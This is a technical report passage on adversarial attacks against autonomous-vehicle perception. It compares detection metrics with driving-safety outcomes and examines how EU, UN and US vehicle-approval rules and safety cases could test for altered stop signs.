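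| Detector and attack | Average precision | Success rate | Collision rate | Safe driving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN, weakest perturbation | 70.9, 22.0 | 96.5, 96.7 | 0.7, 0.7 | 95.8, 96.0 |
| DSGN, patch in the intended direction | 70.9, 65.0 | 96.5, 96.7 | 0.7, 0.9 | 95.8, 95.8 |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch anywhere | 56.5, 53.2 | 96.4, 81.2 | 1.1, 1.4 | 95.3, 80.1 |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch in the intended direction | 56.5, 47.8 | 96.4, 57.5 | 1.1, 4.7 | 95.3, 54.7 |

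The perturbation lowered DSGN's precision by more than two-thirds but had no visible effect on the planned driving. A patch lowered Stereo R-CNN's precision by about nine points and its safe driving rate by more than 40 points.

The positions of the false objects explain most of this. Perturbations produced many false boxes, but nearly all were beside the road, outside the car's planned path. A patch produced only a few, but they could appear in that path. When a randomly placed patch was on the side where the car was going, Stereo R-CNN's safe driving rate was 74.4%, averaged over the three directions. When the patch was elsewhere, the rate was 90.1%, slightly above the 88.1% without an attack.

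Zhang and colleagues suspected that false boxes tend to appear on roadsides because trees, walls and parked cars have a more complex texture than asphalt. When they replaced the roadside in attacked images with road texture, the false boxes disappeared. They show this for one scene per detector, so the test demonstrates the mechanism more than it measures its effect.

The definition of a correct detection probably contributes too. A predicted box counts only if it overlaps the real one by more than 70%, measured as the shared volume divided by the combined volume. If a box of length *L* has the right size but is shifted forward by *s*, the overlap is

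(*L* − *s*)/(*L* + *s*).

For a car 4 m long, the overlap between the detected and true boxes (intersection over union) falls below 70% once the detected box is shifted more than 0.71 m along the car's length. The benchmark then counts both a missed car and a false detection, although a planner that leaves a metre or two of space would still avoid the real car. The perturbations shifted some boxes slightly, but the study does not report how much of the loss in precision came from shifted boxes and how much from false ones.

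The paper's conclusion that precision and safety are "decoupled" is too strong. Under the strongest perturbation, Stereo R-CNN's collision rate for moves to the right rose from 3.3% to 11.3%, or from about 17 collisions to 56 with 600 scenes. DSGN's rose from 1.7% to 5.9%. These increases look small in the paper's preferred measure, the safe driving rate, because collisions are rare to begin with.

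The study may overstate how dangerous the patch is. Of the 40.6 points that Stereo R-CNN lost in the worst case, about 39 came from scenes in which the planner found no path, and fewer than two came from additional collisions. A car that finds no path past a false obstacle might brake hard in traffic or simply wait. The study counts both outcomes as unsafe and cannot distinguish them, because the planner ran only once, from a single moment, and the car never moved or sensed the scene again.

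### Scoring detections by the plan they produce

Zhang and colleagues checked whether a plan was safe. A related method asks whether the errors changed the plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed it in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. The tester runs the same planner twice, once with the objects that the detector reported and once with the true objects, and compares the results. The planner in this method gives a probability for each position the car might occupy at each future moment. If *p*ₜ is the distribution planned from the true objects and *q*ₜ the one planned from the detections, the score is

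Σₜ Σₓ *p*ₜ(*x*) ln(*p*ₜ(*x*)/*q*ₜ(*x*)).

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The score is zero if the detection errors did not affect the plan.

In a simple example, a planner chooses only between braking and driving on. The car is travelling at 30 mph with a stopped van 25 m ahead in its lane, and eight cars are parked on side streets more than 60 m away. When the planner receives all nine objects correctly, it brakes with a probability of 98%.

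| Detector | Objects found | Probability of braking | Planner-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses only the van | 8 of 9 | 5% | 2.84 |
| Misses five distant cars | 4 of 9 | 97% | 0.002 |

For the detector that misses the van, the score is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.05) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.95) = 2.84. By the ordinary count, that detector is twice as good as the other one, yet it is the one that would lead the car to drive into the van. The score gives near objects more weight without an explicit rule, because the planner already responds more strongly to them.

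The weakness is that the result depends on both the detector and the planner. If a planner looks only three seconds ahead, it ignores a lorry 80 m away at this speed, so missing the lorry adds nothing to the score. A planner that looks eight seconds ahead might change lanes for the lorry, in which case the same miss would raise the score. A bad planner can even hide a detector's errors. PlanT 2.0, the simulated driver that ignored obstacles after researchers removed the cones it had learned to react to, would plan the same path whether or not a detector found those obstacles.

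A difference between two plans does not necessarily mean danger. If the planner passes a parked van on the left when given the true objects and on the right when given the detections, the score can be high even though both paths are safe. The comparison is also open-loop, so it can miss small steering errors that build up as the car moves.

Zhang and colleagues compared two planning algorithms and concluded that the choice did not matter for their results, but their test does not support this conclusion. With perfect knowledge of the objects, A* drove safely in 85.2% of moves to the right and greedy best-first search in 82.3%. That gap of 2.9 points is almost as large as the 3.3 points that DSGN lost for the same manoeuvre under the strongest perturbation. More importantly, they ran greedy best-first search only with perfect knowledge of the objects. Two planners that perform similarly when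 the objects are right can still react very differently to a false box in the lane.

### Can a second sensor stop the error?

A second sensor can reveal an error in the first, as is often argued against single-sensor attacks, but how reliably it does so depends on how the fusion stage combines the two. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss an obstacle 5% of the time, independently. If the car accepts an object that either sensor reports, it misses 0.25% of obstacles, but it also accepts every false object from either sensor. If it requires both sensors to agree, it rejects a false object that appears in only one sensor's data, but hiding a real object from one sensor is enough to make the car miss it.

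Real fusion software usually weighs the sensors instead of applying a fixed rule, so an attacker may need to influence only the one that currently counts most. Localization gives a simple case. If GNSS and LiDAR estimate the car's position with error variances σ²_G and σ²_L, the best weighted average gives GNSS a weight of

σ²_L/(σ²_G + σ²_L).

With typical errors of 1 m for GNSS and 0.1 m for LiDAR, the GNSS weight is 1%, and a false satellite position 10 m away shifts the estimated position by only 10 cm. If the LiDAR error grows to 2 m, perhaps on a road with few landmarks, the weight becomes 80% and the shift 8 m. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) exploited such moments in *Drift with Devil*, and the survey reports that their false GPS signals led a fusion-based system off the road.

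An attacker can also fool both sensors with one object. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* by changing the shape of objects such as a traffic cone. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the laser reflections, so the two sensors no longer fail independently. If each sensor misses the object in 90% of frames, both must miss it in the same frame at least 80% of the time, compared with 0.25% in the example above. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe the result as a 3D-printed cone that looks broken.

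Their evidence differs by level:

| Level | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Altered objects in recorded scenes, with fusion-based detectors | Hidden in more than 90% of attempts |
| Component, with physical objects | Printed objects captured by a real camera and LiDAR | The attack still worked |
| Simulation | A driving system approaching the object | Collision in every run |

This is enough to reject the claim that a camera and a LiDAR together always prevent a system-level effect. The printed cone removes much of the doubt about whether the sensors would record the shape correctly, and the simulation shows what the driving software does when both detectors fail. It is reasonable to infer a physical collision from these two results, but no test had a physical car approach the printed cone under the control of its own driving software.

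Later work suggests that an attacker may not need to fool both sensors. According to the survey, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022) changed only the LiDAR data, placing false points so that LiDAR dominated the fused result. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2024), also cited in the survey, attacks fusion-based detectors through a single sensor. The survey also cites benchmarks in which fusion made single-sensor attacks harder. These findings are compatible, since a defence can make an attack harder without preventing it.

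Delayed sensor data can also cause perception errors. In its own test on nuScenes, the survey's team delayed the LiDAR data by one second before BEVFusion, a widely used detector, combined them with the camera images. The detector then missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 m in that second, so it might already have driven through the scene in the LiDAR data. According to the survey, published attacks can slow detection by more than eight seconds in some cases, while earlier tests of misaligned sensors had typically assumed less than half a second. The survey also notes that BEVFusion is unusually sensitive to late LiDAR data. The test did not include a timestamp check, which could allow a driving system to discard such an old scan and rely on the camera.

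### The attacks that stopped halfway

Researchers have written much less about why some perception errors don't affect driving than about how others do. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarize the 21 papers in their taxonomy of system-level attacks, and only one summary, of Wang and colleagues' stop-sign study, describes an attempt to explain why earlier attacks had no effect on the vehicle.

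The taxonomy includes only papers that report a failure of the vehicle, so it excludes experiments in which every attacked car drove on safely. The 21 papers can therefore show which chains lead to a crash, but not how often a successful attack on a detector leads to one.

A car that drives on safely after a perception error also doesn't show why the error did no harm. The detector may have recovered in time, the tracker may have filled the gap, data from another sensor may have outweighed the false reading, or the false object may have been beside the road. Researchers would have to record the output of every module during the run to tell these explanations apart, then repeat the run with one module's output corrected at a time. The Donkey Car experiment made one such correction, to the obstacle positions, for an ordinary driving failure.

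## How approval rules combine the three kinds of evidence

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle. A national authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks the design against common rules, and the approval covers every vehicle of that type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for driverless vehicles. It applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and to automated valet parking. Driver assistance comes under other rules, so this regulation would not cover openpilot or the sign displays in the four production cars.

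Manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under this scheme. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added requirements for valet parking, as a step towards lifting the limit for parking systems, but left the general rules on testing and simulation almost unchanged.

### Documents, simulation, track and road

| Evidence | What the authority does | Main limit |
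|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | Reviews the hazard analysis, safety concept and test results, with spot checks | The manufacturer produces them |
| Safety management audit | Checks how the company designs, tests and monitors its system | A certificate lasts up to three years and concerns the organization |
| Simulation | Considers results from software that has gone through a credibility assessment | Cannot replace the required physical tests |
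| Test track | Conducts or witnesses tests such as lane keeping, cut-ins and collision avoidance | A minimum set of scenarios |
| Public road | Checks responses to junctions, speed limit signs and road works | Must not endanger other road users |
| Reports after sale | Receives immediate notice of serious collisions and a yearly report | Arrives after people are already using the vehicle |

All the required physical tests assess system-level effects. Results from component-level tests can count towards approval only if the manufacturer includes them in its documents. The regulation requires "adequate robustness" of perception against sensor malfunctions and adverse environmental conditions, but it doesn't quantify this or set a minimum detection rate.

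It does set figures for driving, and some of them imply a limit on perception. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above a threshold. For a vehicle with belted passengers, the published thresholds match

ρ + τ/2 + *v*/(2β),

where *v* is the closing speed, ρ = 0.1 s is the time to start braking, τ = 0.3 s is the time to reach full braking and β = 6 m/s² is the deceleration. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or 27 m. A tracker that needs four detections at 20 frames a second would use up more than the 0.1 seconds before it even opened a track. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, which gives the tracker about 14 frames. A car whose perception is too slow would fail this test, although nobody scores its detector.

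The required tests also check for false alarms. The vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

The regulation's suggested target for overall safety is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. Under the rule for rare crashes used earlier, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. This would take 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, about five and a half years. The authority therefore has to decide on approval long before driving data alone could show whether the vehicles meet the target.

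In one required check, the authority feeds in the signals that a faulty unit would produce and observes how the vehicle reacts. This is similar to the Camry experiment, in which researchers replaced the lane network's output. The check can show whether an error in one module affects the driving. But it is meant to represent an internal fault, and a camera pointed at an altered sign is working correctly.

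None of the listed tests includes an altered sign. An authority can request extra scenarios within the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. A manufacturer could try to avoid a test with altered signs by limiting the domain to roads with intact signs. However, the vehicle also has to detect when it leaves its domain, and it can't detect that someone has altered a sign if it doesn't detect the sign.

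### What the credibility assessment demands

Before simulation results can count as evidence, the manufacturer has to show what its simulation toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces physical data and whether it suits the scenarios being tested. It submits a "simulation handbook" that covers software versions, the training of the people involved, data sources, modelling assumptions and known limitations. The assessment should then define the conditions in which the authority can rely on the simulation.

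The manufacturer first checks the simulation code for errors, estimates the numerical error and varies the inputs to find which affect the result most. It then compares simulated and physical results. The regulation suggests metrics such as detection rate, speed over time and the moment when braking begins, so the comparison can cover the sensors as well as the vehicle's behaviour. Finally, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and model structure, calculates its effect on the result and adds a suitable safety margin.

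Suppose paired braking tests show that the real car stops on average 0.3 m further on than the simulated one, and that the standard deviation of the differences is 0.5 m. If the differences are normally distributed, the simulated car has to stop at least 0.3 + 1.64 × 0.5 = 1.12 m before a pedestrian for the real car to stop in time in 95% of cases. If the mean and standard deviation come from only ten pairs of runs, this margin rises to 1.26 m.

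These demands are sensible, but they leave the manufacturer a lot of choice. The manufacturer proposes how closely simulation and reality must agree and has to justify that tolerance to the authority. Validating "one or more" of the sensor model, the vehicle model and the complete system can be enough. The authority may test the integrated toolchain physically but does not have to. The regulation also defines open-loop and closed-loop testing without specifying when a manufacturer must use each.

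The hardest requirement to meet is that the validation scenarios must be enough to show that the toolchain performs the same way in scenarios nobody has compared with reality. For ordinary traffic, a manufacturer can support this by covering a wide range of speeds, road layouts and weather. Such coverage is weak support for simulated attacks, because an attack pattern may exploit the simulator's errors.

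### UN Regulation No. 185

The UN's vehicle forum adopted international rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognize each other's type approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

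The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. In its treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports 62 parties, so 13 objections would stop it.

The treaty notice contradicts a June report by UN News (2026) that the rules would take effect in about a month. The notice sets no later date of application, so once the regulation takes effect, it will apply immediately in every member country that has not objected or opted out.

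The regulation gives manufacturers more freedom than the EU's list of tests. In UN meeting reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Manufacturers still have to support it with simulation, track tests and road trials, and the system has to drive at least as well as a competent human, as UN News reports. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global version contained no single performance metric.

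The strictness of the rules will depend partly on a guidance document that was still a draft in September. GlobalAutoRegs lists March 2027 as the expected date for a vote on it, after the regulation is due to take effect.

### Who is responsible for an altered sign

The EU regulation refers cybersecurity to UN Regulation No. 155, which requires the manufacturer to hold a certificate for its cybersecurity management system and to assess and treat the risks to each vehicle type. The manufacturer must also test its security measures before approval, and the authority checks a sample of these measures on a vehicle.

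An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Most involve access to the vehicle's computers, communications or software updates, but a few involve deceptive inputs without an intrusion. These include false satellite positioning signals, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and using a magnet to manipulate a sensor in the gearbox. LiDAR spoofing arguably fits the entry on sensor interference. Altered road signs and patches on the road are not on the list.

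The omission does not exempt manufacturers, because they must also consider "any other relevant risk". But a manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign is not a cyber threat to the vehicle's electronics. The listed countermeasures also help little, because an ordinary metal sign, unlike a digital message, carries nothing a car can use to check its authenticity.

Three voluntary standards divide the work similarly. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its design is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera that misses a sign in low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering, in which the manufacturer describes possible attacks and rates their feasibility and harm. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety risks from errors in AI components, including errors caused by gaps in training data.

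| Document | How it could apply to an altered stop sign | Numerical robustness threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | As a missed detection, or as a cyber threat under Regulation 155 | None |
| UN Regulation 155 | As an "other relevant risk" | None |
| ISO 21448 | If dirt, damage or innocent graffiti causes the miss | None |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | If the manufacturer includes it as an attack scenario | None |
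| ISO/PAS 8800 | As an error of the neural network | None |

Responsibility for the same missed sign can therefore fall to different teams, depending on whether a vandal or an attacker applied the sticker. If the safety team tests only ordinary graffiti and the security team tests only intrusions, nobody tests a pattern designed to deceive the camera. The EU regulation reduces this risk by requiring safety and cybersecurity departments to communicate effectively and assessors to know both fields, but it does not specify which department must run the test.

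### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve designs before sale. The standards prescribe many vehicle features, but none includes a test of whether an automated driving system responds to an altered stop sign. States can add their own conditions, as California does with its permits for driverless cars.

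US federal regulators act mainly after vehicles are on the road. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and seek a recall, as it has with Waymo. In 2021, it also ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or level 2 driver assistance, and revised the order in 2025. These reports may never include a missed stop that harms nobody, because only a crash triggers them. The EU's yearly reports also cover cybersecurity incidents and newly identified safety-relevant scenarios.

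A recall can happen before any real attack. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep remotely. That case involved an intrusion, so it does not settle whether NHTSA would treat vulnerability to a printed pattern as a defect.

The two systems may move closer together. NHTSA asked for views on the draft Global Technical Regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) to inform the US position. Adopting the regulation at the UN would not change US law without a separate domestic rule. A document that NHTSA submitted to the UN working group in October, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the safety case and safety management as possible chapters.

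### A safety case for an altered stop sign

No test can support the claim that "an altered stop sign will not cause a missed stop", because it covers every alteration, including removal of the sign. A testable version might be that, in dry daylight and at up to 35 mph, the car stops before the line in at least 99% of approaches to a stop sign on which an attacker has placed a printed pattern. The pattern covers no more than a quarter of the sign's face, the attacker knows the detector, and the 99% rate must hold for each pattern.

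The evidence could form three steps:

| Step | Evidence | Assumption behind it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds the sign in time | Films of approaches to clean signs, signs with meaningless stickers and signs with designed patterns | The car uses the same camera and detector | A pattern that hides the sign until the car is too close to stop |
| The software responds correctly | Closed-loop simulation using the filmed detections in their original order | Simulated and physical cars agree when the sign is altered | A physical car that misses a stop after the simulated one passed |
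| The car stops before the line | Track runs with altered signs and the driving software in control | The tested patterns are as effective as any the attacker could make | A more effective pattern within the same limits |

For YOLO v2, the redesigned pattern from 2023 would defeat the first step.

The track runs need a further control, because a car may stop for a sign that its camera missed but its map includes. The map is a legitimate protection, but the claim then depends on the map being accurate. Testers could repeat the runs with a temporary sign that is not on the map to find out whether the camera or the map made the car stop.

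The assumption that joins simulation to the track limits how much the simulated runs can prove. Let *s* be the probability that the simulated car misses a stop, and *m* the probability that the physical car misses one in a case that the simulated car passed. The physical car's violation rate is then at most

*s* + *m*.

Suppose 3,000 independent simulated runs and 30 matching track runs produce no violations. With 95% confidence for each figure, *s* is below 0.1% and *m* is below 9.5%. These limits add up to 9.6%, far above the 1% in the claim. The 30 track runs alone give a limit of 9.5%, so without another reason to trust the simulator, the 3,000 simulated runs do not improve that limit.

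Simulation can still improve the argument by finding the speeds and patterns with the smallest margin, so that testers can use their track time on the hardest cases. This works only if the simulator ranks the cases correctly. To support the 99% claim from physical runs alone, testers would need 299 runs without a violation, which would take about 50 to 75 hours at the Lincoln tests' pace of 10 to 15 minutes per run.

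Even those hours would cover only one pattern. If testers split 30 successful runs equally among ten patterns, each pattern would get three runs, and the violation rate for any single pattern could still be as high as 63%.

The argument also no longer holds once the system changes. A new detector can invalidate the evidence from the films, and a tracker with a shorter memory can invalidate the evidence from the simulation even if the detector stays the same. The manufacturer would have to identify which evidence each update affects and repeat the tests that produced it.

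### Prescribed tests or process rules

Prescribed adversarial tests would give every manufacturer the same minimum to meet and make results comparable between cars. Regulators already prescribe a test in which a pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h, although not all pedestrians walk at that speed, and they could prescribe tests with altered signs in the same way. Under process-based rules, a manufacturer can choose its own attacks and thresholds, and much of the supporting analysis stays on its premises, where the authority can inspect it but the public cannot.

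A fixed set of patterns would make a poor test, though. Manufacturers could train their detectors on those patterns without making the detectors more robust to others. Ready-made patterns would also miss many vulnerable cars. If each pattern has a 6.67% chance of success, as on the four production cars, a car that a tailored pattern would defeat passes a test with one ready-made pattern 93% of the time and a test with ten independent ones half the time.

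Process-based rules deal better with this problem because the manufacturer has full access to its detector and can look for new weaknesses after each update. They can also cover attacks nobody had thought of when the rules were written. But they work only if the manufacturer searches hard and the authority can tell when it hasn't. That may be difficult, because a manufacturer can document a weak attack as thoroughly as a strong one.

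A better rule would prescribe the test procedure but not the patterns. It could specify the attacker's knowledge, the maximum size of the alteration, the speeds, the clean-sign controls and the number of runs. An independent laboratory with confidential access to the detector would design new patterns for each approval and report the violation rate. This would cost more than a fixed test, and manufacturers would have to trust the laboratory with their software.

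Most of the final runs would have to be physical for now. A UN workshop has discussed virtual testing as an alternative to physical tests in vehicle rules, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, the workshop left issues such as credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved.
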